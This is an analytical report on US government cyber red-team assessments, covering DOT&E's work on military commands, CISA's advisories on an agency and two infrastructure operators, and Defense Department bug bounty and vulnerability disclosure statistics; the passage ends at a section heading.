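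Congress also told the Pentagon, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016, to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of each of its weapon systems by the end of 2019. The work focused on weapons already in service, some of which had reached the forces without a cyber test. At the time of the review, the Pentagon had no permanent process for retesting these systems periodically, even though their software ages and new weaknesses are discovered.

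GAO judged it too early to tell whether newer policies and practices were making weapons more secure. The test reports it reviewed date from 2012 to 2017 and mostly reflect older policies and practices, because weapons take so long to develop. The new requirements applied mainly to new programs, which might not reach operational testing for many years. Even a well-protected new weapon may have to connect to an older one, or depend on it for part of its mission.

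Measuring the improvement also requires tests that produce usable data. In March 2026, DOT&E still lacked such data for DCAPES and the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture.

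## What testers found in combatant commands and operational networks

The Cyber Assessment Program (CAP) covers the networks and staffs that US forces already depend on, whereas GAO's review dealt with weapons the Pentagon was still buying. CAP works mostly with the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that direct operations in a region, such as Europe or the Indo-Pacific, or run a worldwide function, such as transport or nuclear deterrence. In fiscal 2023, most of the commands and services assessed had effective outer defenses, but red teams that got past them generally succeeded. Two years later, DOT&E reported that red teams were finding it harder to get in and to keep their access.

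### How the program works

Congress established the program in fiscal 2003 and directed DOT&E to run the evaluations during major exercises. DOT&E still used the label "information assurance and interoperability" in a later budget document and as the title of its 2013 chapter. In 2011 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the services and commands to build a realistic cyber environment into every major exercise.

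Exercises let testers watch a whole headquarters at work as commanders make decisions over live networks. DOT&E pays for a red team to play the enemy's hackers and for assessors from the services' test agencies and federally funded research centers to record what happens. Opposing-force leads work out how each intrusion would affect the mission and report this to the exercise controllers, who can write it into the scenario. According to DOT&E's *FY20 Cybersecurity*, a large exercise typically cost $8 million to $18 million, and the cyber assessment $400,000 to $800,000.

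The exercise is the last step in what DOT&E calls a Cyber Readiness Campaign. Earlier in the campaign, testers may stage attacks so that defenders can tune their sensors, or take leaders through contingency plans at a tabletop exercise. They may also use a cyber range, a closed network where they can try attacks too dangerous for a live network. Some events are "purple team" sessions, in which attackers and defenders share information and the system's owners fix flaws almost immediately. Close-access teams try to get into the buildings. In fiscal 2025 they carried out nine missions, and at several facilities they found physical weaknesses that made a cyber intrusion possible.

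DOT&E writes a classified report on each command or service it assesses. The public version is a chapter in its annual report, which seldom identifies which command had a given weakness.

### Persistent cyber operations

DOT&E also pays for persistent cyber operations, which can last for months, to give red teams more time than an exercise allows. When an exercise begins, these teams hand over the access they have gained to the red team playing the enemy.

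In one of these operations, in fiscal 2023, three red teams worked in several parts of the world for about six months and supported exercises at Indo-Pacific Command and Transportation Command. Their targets were based on intelligence about real cyber threats. In fiscal 2025, red teams used access they had gained at commands around the world to target activity in other regions. An attacker can thus reach a command through a network that its defenders don't watch.

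Unlike white-card access, this access comes from an actual break-in by the red team. But the break-in may have happened months earlier, so, as with a white card, the result doesn't show whether the defenders would have stopped a new intrusion during the exercise.

The longer operations have found flaws that shorter tests missed. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* reports that they found a number of critical vulnerabilities that nobody had previously detected. Early in the pandemic, when the Pentagon quickly introduced a telework system called Commercial Virtual Remote, a persistent team found configuration faults that could have let an adversary into the commands' unclassified networks. The team told Cyber Command, and the Pentagon's chief information officer issued instructions for fixing the faults.

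DOT&E admitted in *Cyber Assessment Program*, its chapter for fiscal 2021, that a shortage of planners and operators had made the operations more "part-time" than persistent, despite their name.

### The record by year

The yearly totals count different things. DOT&E counted 16 command and service assessments in fiscal 2014, and Nextgov's *Cyber red teams find DOD systems tougher to crack* (2019) gave a figure of 50 for fiscal 2018. Since fiscal 2019, DOT&E's annual chapters have listed events by type. The table separately shows exercises in which assessors examined how an attack affected the mission, because that category is the most stable. The 2017 result comes from Defense Daily, and the 2024 count comes from DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

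| Fiscal year | Events counted | Exercises assessed for mission effects | Main result or development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 16 command and service assessments | – | Regional network defenders took a more active part |
| 2017 | – | – | Defenses were improving, but not enough to keep red teams out |
| 2018 | 50 command and service assessments | – | Red teams ran into greater difficulty more often |
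| 2019 | 38 events, plus 6 persistent operations | 12 | Red teams used stolen credentials to move across networks |
| 2020 | 27 assessments, plus 6 persistent operations | 11 | Critical missions remained at high risk of disruption |
| 2021 | 45, including 6 persistent operations | 12 | Red teams struggled where trained staff defended zero-trust networks |
| 2022 | 49, including 6 persistent operations | 13 | At least two commands' headquarters networks withstood red teams |
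| 2023 | 50, with persistent operations left out | 15 | Perimeters were effective at most commands and services; red teams generally succeeded inside |
| 2024 | 78, including 8 persistent operations | 15 | A new policy required operational tests of cybersecurity tools |
| 2025 | 72, including 6 persistent operations | 16 | Red teams found it harder to gain and keep access |

Exercise testing grew more slowly than the total number of listed activities. Between fiscal 2019 and 2025, listed activities rose from 44 to 72, while exercises assessed for mission effects rose from 12 to 16. In 2025, 29 of the 72 activities were special projects or assessments of the military's own cyber, electronic and other nonkinetic attack capabilities. Those activities don't measure how well a command can defend itself.

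DOT&E's figures vary even for a single year. For fiscal 2019, it cited "nearly 40" assessments in its summary and listed 38 events and six persistent operations in its table. A year later, it gave the 2019 total as 46. The count fell in 2020, largely because of the pandemic. DOT&E doesn't give the share of exercises in which the red team reached its objectives in any of these annual accounts.

### The perimeter and the interior

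In fiscal 2023, DOT&E assessed nine combatant commands and four services and found effective perimeter defenses at most of them. Defenders at several commands were better than in earlier years at keeping intruders out and detecting threats quickly, and they stopped more red teams short of their objectives. But defenses against intruders who had already entered were often lacking.

DOT&E reviewed exercises from fiscal 2014 through 2020 and concluded that defenders have particular trouble detecting an attacker who is moving around a network in search of a target. Stolen credentials are one reason, because an intruder who logs in with a clerk's real password looks much like the clerk. In addition, a firewall at the edge of the network does not inspect traffic between machines inside it. In fiscal 2019, red teams used stolen credentials to move across networks, raise their privileges and take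 important military information "at will". They then helped the exercise's enemy force use that information against the command.

Defenders may also be relying on protections that have stopped working. Military networks have several layers of defense, some run by organizations far above the local unit. During 2022, DOT&E repeatedly found that upper layers had failed without the knowledge of the units that depended on them. More recently, commands moving to cloud systems have put several missions on the same infrastructure, so one intrusion could affect them all.

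In fiscal 2022, at least two commands had hardened their headquarters networks so thoroughly that red teams could not break in, or could not move around even when they started with access. An attacker who fails at headquarters can still try the service organizations that support the commands. The following year, DOT&E saw more room for improvement in those organizations, where some local defenders had less training and fewer resources than others.

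### Zero-trust assessments

Zero trust is a way of designing a network so that being inside it does not by itself give anyone access to anything. A full version checks every user and device continuously, limits each account to what its holder needs, divides the network into small segments and encrypts the data. Its designers assume that an intruder has already entered, and DOT&E considers that assumption confirmed by years of red-team results.

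The Pentagon had already struggled with a more traditional approach, the Joint Regional Security Stacks, regional sets of shared security equipment. It installed them on its unclassified network even though several assessments had indicated that they did not help against realistic threats. In fiscal 2020, DOT&E specialists and a red team from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's network, tested the version for the secret network. The poor results contributed to the agency's decision to shut down the existing stacks on that network. The department's chief information officer postponed installing any more there until fiscal 2023.

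That same year, DOT&E helped assess a zero-trust prototype built on Microsoft's Office 365. Early results suggested that the design, if implemented properly, could be significantly more secure than the department's existing perimeter defenses. In fiscal 2021, DOT&E conducted 15 assessments of the department's use of Office 365. It concluded that zero-trust principles improved data protection and could help defenders who had the right tools and enough staff and training.

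Progress on real networks was slower. By fiscal 2022 some organizations had automated parts of their security, and better monitoring had helped defenders succeed. But DOT&E still found gaps in multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and in how organizations controlled powerful accounts. Organizations also struggled to divide their networks and restrict access to data. DOT&E had not seen a complete zero-trust implementation in 2022 or 2023, and expected one to take several more years. It completed two assessments of one cloud provider's zero-trust environment in 2023, but limits on access to proprietary infrastructure kept the department from testing commercial clouds independently.

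Zero trust looks promising, but its benefit is hard to quantify because DOT&E has not published how often red teams succeeded against zero-trust designs and older ones under similar conditions. The well-defended enclaves it praised in 2023 had adopted some zero-trust principles, but they had also been through several rounds of testing and improvement, and either could explain why they did well. In 2022, DOT&E described trained, well-equipped defenders as the most critical factor in surviving an attack.

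### Better defenses or weaker red teams?

In 2025, DOT&E said red teams were finding it harder to get in and stay in, and it had made a similar remark seven years earlier. Its explanation in fiscal 2018, quoted in C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon’s red team hackers need more time, personnel and money* (2019), was that network defenses had improved and that red teams had not had enough time to prepare the range of attacks their assigned adversary would use. Defense One's *The Teams Who Test US Cyber Defenses Aren’t Being Tough Enough* (2019) adds that the best teams had more work than they could handle and that teams lacked the time and money to develop new tools.

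There is good evidence that defenses improved. BloombergQuint's *The Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Is Falling Behind* describes a DOT&E analysis of four years of exercise reports, in which defenders became better at detection. The two headquarters networks in 2022 are stronger evidence, because a red team that already had access could not move around, and a shortage of time to break in can't explain that. DOT&E also reported in 2023 that commands almost always did better when it assessed them again. That result slightly overstates the improvement, because a command knows what the testers found last time and can fix those flaws first.

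But red teams can have more trouble getting in without the commands becoming much safer from a major intelligence service. In 2019 most of the teams operated at the moderate threat tier or below, and in 2022 DOT&E claimed improvement only against low- and mid-level threats. If defenders learn to stop the red teams' methods and the teams have no money for new ones, the teams will fail more often, but a foreign service with better tools might still get in.

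Both explanations are probably right, but the published results don't show how much each contributes. To separate their effects, DOT&E would have to report how long comparable teams, starting from the same position, needed to get into the same network in different years. In the 2025 chapter, DOT&E again asked for more resources for the red teams.

### What commanders allow in an exercise

Even a strong red team can test only what the exercise permits. If a commander lets the team shut down the network, hundreds of other people may lose days of training. Every exercise that DOT&E joined in fiscal 2021 had a red team, but the authorities in charge seldom let participants experience the effects of a realistic attack. DOT&E warned that this gave troops and leaders false confidence. It had given a similar warning in its fiscal 2017 chapter, when commands usually trained in what it considered a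 relatively benign cyber environment.

As a result, in 2022, ten years after the chairman's order, DOT&E had only limited data on whether forces could keep a mission going under attack by an advanced adversary. It had evidence from 2020 that commands that regularly trained under cyber attack sustained their missions better and with fewer losses. Those commands may also have been better prepared to begin with, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

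Some commands have since made their exercises more realistic. In fiscal 2023, Indo-Pacific Command led a shift from training exercises to "mission rehearsals", in which staff practice operations they might have to carry out. But in 2025 commands were still wary of disrupting training, and they allowed controlled, low-impact effects. Red teams can avoid such disruption by using cyber ranges. In its fiscal 2016 chapter, DOT&E suggested that ranges might be the only acceptable place for a full attack of the kind an advanced nation-state could mount. However, a range can't reproduce everything about a working headquarters, including the staff who would have to cope with the attack.

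### Attacks by radio

Defending office networks is not enough to protect military systems, because an attacker can hide malicious data in a radio signal and disrupt equipment that has no internet connection. DOT&E also worries about attacks on the data buses that link the components of an aircraft, ship or vehicle, such as the widely used 1553 bus.

In both fiscal 2022 and 2023, DOT&E reported that relatively simple radio-frequency attacks could seriously disrupt missions. The 2022 finding drew on assessment events, major exercises and a few operational tests. DOT&E did not publish the number of attacks or name the missions they disrupted. For safety, testers reproduced some of the effects without carrying out the attacks, so not every disruption shows that a team could have broken into the equipment.

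The most detailed public example concerns transponders, which aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly. An adversary who could manipulate transponder messages might confuse the people deciding what to shoot at. DOT&E gathered two years of data on how transponder malfunctions could affect a mission. By 2023, DOT&E had developed a safe way to introduce these effects to aircraft flying in exercises. In 2025, testers were still studying transponder weaknesses, along with data links used by the military and civilians.

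Jeff Jurgensen, a Pentagon spokesman, told DefenseScoop that such attacks are harder to carry out but become more attractive to an adversary as the department's ground networks improve. A command with a strong network perimeter may therefore face more of them.

### Nuclear command and control

The Pentagon publishes least about the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry orders to the nuclear forces. DOT&E took part in classified assessments of these systems throughout fiscal 2019 and briefed the department's most senior leaders on the results. The briefings drew much more attention to the problem, but DOT&E did not publish what had caused the concern.

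Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, later ordered the organizations that run these systems to harden them. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E met with 20 of those organizations to review their repairs and reported many important improvements, but the meetings don't show whether a red team could still have got in.

The systems are hard to test directly because they mix old and new equipment, and their operators lack the capacity to support a test while doing their normal work. In 2023 DOT&E was paying for a detailed virtual copy of some of the older systems, which would let red teams try attacks that would be hard to attempt on the working ones.

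During the Global Thunder 2025 exercise, assessors also saw measurable improvements in Strategic Command's defenses, particularly in combining sensor data from several separate nuclear command networks to judge whether the mission was at risk. DOT&E did not publish the measurements.

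## What CISA's red team found in civilian agencies and critical infrastructure

CISA has published detailed accounts of three red-team assessments, one at a federal civilian agency and two at critical infrastructure operators outside the federal government. In all three, the team took over the organization's Windows domain, the shared directory that controls who can log in to which machine. It did less well against the operators' most sensitive systems. At one operator it reached neither of its two targets, and at the other it reached several but not the industrial equipment.

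CISA wrote each account in coordination with the organization concerned and names none of the organizations. Three cases are too few to show how often the team succeeds. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, CISA's November 2024 advisory on one of the operators, gives some indication by reporting that the team gets into the directory in most of its engagements and rarely meets defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly and effectively.

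### How an assessment starts and how long it lasts

CISA's red team tests infrastructure operators only at their request. Civilian agencies may not have a choice, because federal law lets CISA look for threats and vulnerabilities in their systems without giving them advance notice or getting their authorization. Military red teams, by contrast, need approval for each event.

Each operator's test lasted about three months and had two phases. In the first, the team tried to get in, stay hidden and reach "sensitive business systems" chosen by trusted agents inside the organization. In the second, it staged 13 conspicuous events, such as sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network, to see whether anyone would react.

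In its SILENTSHIELD assessments, CISA begins by imitating a foreign state's hackers for a long period without announcing it. CISA has publicly described one of these assessments, which took about eight months of 2023. The team worked covertly for five months, about as long as the persistent operations on military networks, then spent three months helping the defenders. Late in the covert phase, after meeting its first objectives, the team began to imitate a wider range of attackers, often less skilled ones, to draw attention. It also left the system logs intact so that the defenders could reconstruct the attack.

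### SILENTSHIELD at a civilian agency

The agency had a group of servers running Solaris, a Unix operating system, and a larger Windows network. According to CISA's July 2024 advisory, the team entered the Solaris side through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. The team promptly told the trusted agents about the flaw, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly. During those weeks, someone added code for exploiting the flaw to a popular attack toolkit. CISA also learned that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw, but doesn't specify where.

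On the server, the team found old backup files that any user could read. One held the scrambled password of a privileged account. The password was weak enough to crack, and because most Solaris servers had the same local accounts, the team could use it to log in to many of them. The agency had changed the password on the rest. To reach those, the team captured the password that the agency's security scanner used when it regularly logged in to each machine to check for vulnerabilities. This gave the team full control of the Solaris servers.

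The red team had no Windows passwords, however, and could not cross to the Windows network. So it sent phishing emails to several employees who regularly dealt with the public, and one of them ran the malicious attachment. From that employee's workstation, the team found a file of unencrypted passwords that a former employee had left on an open network drive. Two of the passwords were for accounts with wide administrative powers, and nobody had changed them in more than eight years.

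One protection, the agency's identity management system, did slow the team down by blocking several common ways of reusing stolen credentials. But some accounts, including those two, weren't enrolled in it, so the team used them. It then took over a server that administrators used to connect to other machines, and waited until an administrator of the whole domain logged in. The team stole that administrator's session and used it to copy the credentials of every account in the domain. It could then reach the agency's most sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection.

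The agency's domain also had trust relationships with other federal organizations, so their networks accepted some of each other's accounts. The team used one of these relationships to get into a partner's directory and crack an account's weak password. The account had too few privileges for the team to go further at that partner, but it led to a more powerful account at a second partner, where the team gained access to a machine. According to CISA, regular assessments and audits rarely test such routes because the routes cross the boundaries of ownership and legal agreements. A yearly FISMA evaluation by one agency's inspector general could easily miss them.

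### What the agency's defenders saw

In its summary, CISA states that the defenders did not detect the team during the covert phase. Its fuller account is more complicated, because several people and tools at the agency did notice parts of the intrusion:

- Security software quarantined several of the team's tools, including the program from the first deceptive e-mail, but staff did not always review its alerts.
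- Solaris administrators spent weeks investigating strange network behavior without telling the security operations center, the unit responsible for monitoring. The team watched them do it and reinstalled its tools elsewhere.
- Forensic staff wrote an incident report on the break-in at the web server, but did not work out how far the team had spread.

The agency's tools did not flag 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic that a bug in one of the team's programs produced in an afternoon. When the team announced itself after five months, nobody at the agency had asked CISA whether any suspicious activity was part of a test. The test therefore shows that an intruder could remain for months, but not how long the agency would have taken to find one.

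For the next three months, the team met the defenders every week but withheld file names and internet addresses so that the defenders would have to find the traces themselves. The defenders wrote a detection rule based on one of the team's programs. The rule found several similar programs but none of the six other families of tools the team was using. The defenders were used to catching the agency's internal red team, and CISA's team, which had different habits, got past nearly all of their rules. Military commands that face the same red teams year after year may have a similar weakness.

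Poor records made the search harder. The agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days and kept quarantined files for only 30. It had moved some important data into long-term storage without analyzing it. The defenders didn't monitor the network's requests for internet addresses, which intruders can use to communicate, because they believed the agency's parent organization was doing so. DOT&E found a similar problem on military networks in 2022, when local units relied on higher-level protections that had failed.

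CISA's main advice was to look for unusual behavior instead of known attack tools. An intruder can easily replace a program or rename a file, but still has to log in, move between machines and send data out. To recognize this, defenders need to know what activity is normal on their network. CISA also criticized how the agency divided up its staff, because the security operations center had to go through several IT teams to change its detection rules. Investigators also discussed the case using accounts on the network that the red team had compromised.

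The collaboration helped the agency respond faster to known techniques, though CISA gives no response times. The agency also removed more than 30 percent of its service accounts, which are for programs rather than people, and rebuilt some groups of servers from scratch.

### A large operator with several sites

The first infrastructure operator had sites across the United States and a security program that CISA considered mature. The operator regularly ran penetration tests and fixed the weaknesses they revealed. CISA reports in its February 2023 advisory that the team examined more than three million of the operator's internet addresses in 2022 without finding an easily exploitable service.

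The team next sent deceptive e-mails to seven employees, built a rapport with some of them, and invited them to a virtual meeting that required a download. Two employees at different sites fell for it. From one of their workstations, the team looked up which ordinary users had administrator rights on an important server, then tricked one of those users in the same way.

That server was set up to store the login credentials of everyone who connected to it. The team made a domain controller, which verifies logins for the whole domain, connect to it. With the captured credentials, the team could forge the electronic tickets that Windows machines accept as proof of identity. Those tickets were secured by an account password that the operator had not changed in over a decade. The team then moved from site to site through the servers that install software on other machines, and used the operator's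 device management system to take full control of workstations.

The trusted agents had chosen two sensitive business systems as targets. The team took over three workstations connected to them but got into neither system. One required multi-factor authentication, and the team did not have the passcode. The team had what CISA calls a viable plan for getting into the other, but the first phase ended before the team could try it. A real attacker would not have that deadline, so only the passcode counts as a defense that worked, and the team ran out of time to look for a way around it.

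Strong passwords on service accounts also slowed the team's early progress. The team obtained scrambled passwords for 610 of these accounts but could not crack any. The operator's rules for employees' passwords worked less well. It apparently required a new password every 60 days, but keystrokes the team recorded during one mandatory change showed that the user altered only the last character.

The operator did not detect the team during the covert phase. The team then staged 13 conspicuous events to provoke a response, and 10 drew no reported reaction. Nobody responded when the team created a new account with full control of the domain, or when it connected a domain controller directly to an outside computer. In the other three cases, defenders isolated a machine that was collecting information about the whole directory, antivirus software deleted a well-known malicious file, and four users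 reported a simulated ransomware attack. CISA was therefore slightly too harsh when it wrote in its summary that the operator detected nothing, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

CISA concluded that even an organization with strong outer defenses has to keep testing whether its staff notice an intruder. The operator's earlier penetration tests had probably helped close routes into the network from outside, but they had not prepared its staff to detect someone moving around inside.

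### A second operator, whose defenders fought back

At the second operator, the team's e-mail attack failed. The team e-mailed 13 employees, and one ran two malicious programs, but a security product that the team didn't know about stopped the programs. The team had prepared them against a different product, which it had identified from public information. Keeping part of a defense out of public view can evidently help.

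The team then searched the operator's internet-facing systems and found an outdated service with a known flaw. The same server had a web shell, a small program that lets whoever finds it run commands. The trusted agents thought the shell was probably left over from the operator's vulnerability disclosure program, through which outsiders could report flaws.

The operator's security staff had already warned management about the outdated software, and management had accepted the risk. A participant in the disclosure program then broke in through the flaw, which persuaded management to support a protective filter for web traffic. But the staff set the filter to monitor traffic without blocking it, so the flaw could still be exploited when CISA arrived. CISA blamed the operator's leaders for misjudging how likely an attack was and how much damage it could do.

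The web server had access to a shared store of users' files, where the team found 61 private keys for logging in to other machines. These included keys for two accounts with full control over hundreds of Linux servers. The team had lasting access to four servers within a week and had taken over a Windows domain controller about two weeks after entering. The team also reached six sensitive business systems through a server that the operator used to manage other machines automatically.

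CISA had reported the web shell and the flaw to the operator because it considered them too dangerous to leave open. The defenders began to search for intruders only after that notice, so the test doesn't show whether they would have found the team on their own. They then did better than the defenders in the other two cases. They took the affected website off the public internet, declared an incident a week later, and over several weeks cut off the team's access until the team held only four machines. They discovered the intrusion on the automation server because someone was using a powerful key at unusual times and for unusually long periods.

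In a real attack, the defenders would have had to shut down that server, interrupting hundreds of systems. Their success was also mostly limited to Linux. They missed the team's main techniques on the Windows network, and the team remained for months on some older machines that had no security software.

Eventually the trusted agents and the team agreed that the defenders would keep watching but stop blocking. This let the test continue, much as a white card does when a red team can't get in, but nobody can say how far the team would have got if the defenders had kept blocking. CISA doesn't date every later step, so readers can't separate what the team achieved before the agreement from what it achieved after.

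The trusted agents also asked the team to try administrators' workstations and four network ranges, the last of which contained industrial devices. The team took over workstations that staff normally used to manage more isolated networks and hoped someone would connect one to such a network, but as far as it could tell, nobody did. It entered three of the four ranges but found no route to the industrial devices. It did reach a database that collected the devices' readings, which the operator used to make decisions, and it could have falsified such data. It also opened a screen for monitoring the equipment, but had little time left and did not pursue it.

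The operator's response to the conspicuous events in the second phase was mixed. The network probably blocked the team's first attempt to send out a gigabyte of data, but the team succeeded by sending it in smaller pieces. Hours later, the operator cut off the machine involved. The operator had an alert for new domain administrators, but someone had switched it off. Of nine users who saw the simulated ransomware, two reported it, and another kept closing the window and went on working.

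CISA concluded that this operator relied too much on security software installed on individual machines and monitored the traffic between them too little. As at the multi-site operator, the service-account passwords were strong, and the team could not crack any of the 115 it tried.

### What CISA's yearly statistics count

CISA also publishes figures on a much larger set of tests, its risk and vulnerability assessments. These assess an organization's network and its defenses against known threats, and need not include a long covert attack. *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments*, the index page for the series, lists charts of successful techniques from fiscal 2019 onward and reports describing a typical attack path from fiscal 2020.

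The assessments cover federal civilian agencies, critical infrastructure operators, and some state, local, tribal and territorial bodies. The Coast Guard conducts the assessments of maritime infrastructure. CISA (2024) gives a combined total of 143 for fiscal 2023. The accompanying chart, *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024), lists 145, and CISA does not explain the difference.

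In the charts, testers most often gained initial access through "valid accounts", which means they logged in with a real user's or program's credentials. Deceptive e-mails containing a link were the second most common method. According to CISA's *FY21 RVA Results*, testers used valid accounts to gain initial access in 51.5 percent of that year's assessments.

The 51.5 percent can't be a share of the 112 assessments, because no whole number of assessments produces it. Fifty-seven would be 50.9 percent and 58 would be 51.8 percent. The percentages for all the entry methods also add up to 100, although testers could get into one organization in several ways. Each percentage matches a whole number out of 136, so CISA seems to have counted 136 successful entries, 70 of them through valid accounts. The same arithmetic gives 327 successful entries for fiscal 2023.

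| | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 112 | 143 (145 on the chart) |
| Published figure for valid accounts | 51.5% | 41.28% |
| Published figure for e-mailed links | 36.0% | 26.30% |
| Successful entries implied by the percentages | 136 | 327 |
| Of these, through valid accounts | 70 | 135 |
| Of these, through e-mailed links | 49 | 86 |

Valid accounts' published share of recorded entries fell by about ten percentage points from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2023, but the implied number of successes rose from 70 in 112 assessments to 135 in 143. If CISA counted each technique no more than once per assessment, testers got in with valid accounts at about 63 percent of organizations in the first year and 94 percent in the last. Some of the increase may come from more thorough record-keeping, since recorded entries per assessment nearly doubled, from 1.2 to 2.3.

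CISA's percentages leave out failed attempts, so they can't show how often a technique works, even though CISA calls them success rates. The charts also combine federal agencies with other organizations, and many of the organizations assessed had asked for the assessment. Readers therefore can't calculate a failure rate for federal agencies from the charts.

The figures are more useful for showing what testers rely on once inside a network. In fiscal 2021, valid accounts made up 72 percent of the recorded ways of keeping access and 47.4 percent of the ways of gaining higher privileges. This fits the three advisories, in which the team made much of its progress using passwords, keys and tickets that the networks accepted as genuine.

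Testers from CISA and the Coast Guard carried out the attacks in the 121 assessments of fiscal 2022, but the results are easy to mistake for statistics about real attacks. The Record's *CISA*, a news article about the assessments, begins with the claim that more than half of all cyberattacks on government agencies, critical infrastructure organizations and state-level bodies involved valid accounts.

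## Bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure at the Defense Department

The Pentagon also invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems. In a bug bounty, it pays them for each valid flaw they report during a limited period. The Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3), part of the Air Force, runs the Pentagon's vulnerability disclosure program, which is permanent, unpaid and open to anyone. According to DC3's *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026), the program had received 59,698 reports since its launch in November 2016, and 33,086 of them were "actionable", meaning something needed fixing.

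No red team has published numbers that large, but outsiders' reports are weaker evidence than red team findings of what an attacker could do. Outsiders mostly examine systems that face the public internet, and in the disclosure program they must stop once they prove a flaw exists.

### From report to repair

Suppose the invented supply depot has a public website where suppliers check their orders. A researcher notices that changing a number in the web address brings up another company's order. The Department of Defense's *DoD Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2016) allows her to test the site remotely, but only as far as needed to prove the flaw. She may not copy data out, knock the site offline, send deceptive e-mails to the clerks, enter the building, or publish her findings without written permission. So she stops after viewing one order and sends in step-by-step instructions for reproducing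 the problem.

The Defense Department promises to acknowledge a researcher's report within one business day. If the flaw is real, staff pass it on for repair through a tracking system that the department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) introduced in the summer of 2018. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the time limit for repair is 7 days for a critical flaw, 21 for a medium one and 60 for a low one. The department warns researchers in its policy that some repairs will take longer because it has to be careful with systems that support troops in combat.

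In a bounty, the depot would choose the systems and dates, and a contractor would recruit the researchers, check their reports and discard duplicates. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) advises system owners to let researchers test working systems instead of copies. In its experience, the copies always differ from the originals, so owners pay for flaws that the real system doesn't have and may miss flaws that it does. The office considers detailed rules, logging and the researchers' concern for their reputations enough to control the risk.

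The legal protection also differs. In the 2016 bounty pilot, the department gave participants consent to use specific hacking techniques. The disclosure policy explicitly grants no authorization, but the department promises not to start or recommend a prosecution or lawsuit against anyone who followed the rules, and to tell prosecutors or plaintiffs that the person complied. If a test reaches a private company's network, that company can still sue. The Department of Justice's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which covers that department's public websites, treats research that complies with it as authorized.

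### Hack the Pentagon

The first federal bug bounty ran from April 18 to May 12, 2016. According to the Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016), it covered five public websites, including defense.gov, and was hosted by HackerOne, a Silicon Valley company that runs such programs. Of the 1,410 people who registered, 252 submitted at least one report. The program paid 117 hackers, according to Dark Reading's *'Hack The Pentagon' Paid 117 Hackers Who Found Bugs In DoD Websites*. Payments ranged from $100 to $15,000.

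The participants submitted 1,189 reports, and the department judged 138 of them, about 12 percent, to be valid and unique. Many of the others were duplicates rather than mistakes, Federal News Network reported. The fact sheet gives only the total, not the number of duplicates for each flaw. Those counts would have been useful, because an attacker would probably also find a flaw that 20 people had found independently.

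The first report arrived 13 minutes after the bounty opened (seven, according to Federal News Network), and HackerOne's *Hack the Pentagon* counts nearly 200 in the first six hours. The popular 13-minute figure is poor evidence of how weak the websites were, because more than a thousand people could start at the same moment and a first report need not be valid.

Then-Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced that the department had fixed all 138 flaws little more than a month after the pilot ended, according to remarks reproduced in the Belfer Center's *Pentagon's First Bug Bounty Exceeded All Expectations*.

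The pilot cost $150,000, or roughly $1,090 for each valid flaw, and about half of the money went to the hackers. Carter says in *'Hack the Pentagon' program reveals 138 security flaws* (2016), an AFP report, that hiring an outside firm for a security audit and vulnerability assessment would have cost more than $1 million. *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, by USDS, the White House technology team that supported the pilot, adds that such an audit might not have covered as much. The saving is an official estimate, since nobody carried out the audit.

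### Later bounties

The Army's bounty followed in November 2016, and the Air Force and Marine Corps later held their own. In an announcement that Dark Reading published as *DOD Announces Digital Vulnerability Disclosure Policy and 'Hack the Army' Kick-Off*, the department said the disclosure policy would cover all of its websites, while bounties would draw researchers to particular high-priority systems.

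Hack the Proxy, a bounty for Cyber Command, went beyond ordinary websites to proxies, which relay internet traffic, and to the virtual private networks and virtual desktops that let staff work remotely. Researchers found one critical flaw, nine high-severity flaws and 21 lesser ones, according to HSToday's *Cyber Command's Bug Bounty Program Uncovers More Than 30 Vulnerabilities*. That is fewer than a quarter of the pilot's total, but a flaw in a system that leads into an internal network can be much more useful to an attacker than one on a public news page.

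In July 2022 the department held a week-long event, Hack U.S., to test whether paying for reports on any of its publicly accessible systems would bring in more serious ones. Under the rules published by HackerOne (2022), anyone in the world could take part, but only high and critical flaws earned money. The organizers set aside $75,000 for the first people to submit such flaws, which limited how many they could pay for, and another $35,000 for awards, such as $3,000 for the best finding on a Navy site. On July 8, four days after the start, they stopped accepting new reports for bounties but kept the awards open.

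In Hack-A-Sat, an Air Force and Space Force contest first held in 2020, teams competed to hack satellite systems. The organizers supplied the targets, so the scores measure the competitors' skill more than the security of the satellites the military depends on.

After dissolving the Defense Digital Service, the office that originally ran the Hack the Pentagon bounties, the department transferred them to the disclosure program. DC3's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that the center has submitted a funding paper for the fiscal 2028 budget cycle.

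### The disclosure program's totals

DC3 publishes a monthly bulletin with running totals. The December 2024 figures in the table come from *Bug Bytes December 2024* (2024), and the February 2026 figures come from *Bug Bytes February 2026* (2026). The 2020 figure comes from a later version of the disclosure policy.

| Date | Reports since launch | Actionable reports since launch |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | More than 24,000 | – |
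| December 2024 | 53,872 | 29,560 |
| December 2025 | 58,436 | – |
| February 2026 | 58,981 | 31,835 |
| April 2026 | 59,698 | 33,086 |

The bulletins label the larger total "vulnerabilities", but it includes reports that needed no action. Quoting it as a count of flaws overstates the actionable total by about 80 percent.

The actionable total is also a poor guide to when researchers found the flaws. Between the February and April 2026 bulletins it rose by 1,251, while the total for all reports rose by only 717, so DC3 must have worked through older reports or reclassified some. The cumulative count of researchers fell from 7,833 in DC3's *Bug Bytes November 2025* (2025) to 5,607 three months later. A cumulative count can fall only through a correction or a change in counting method, so comparisons across those months are unreliable.

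### Defense contractors

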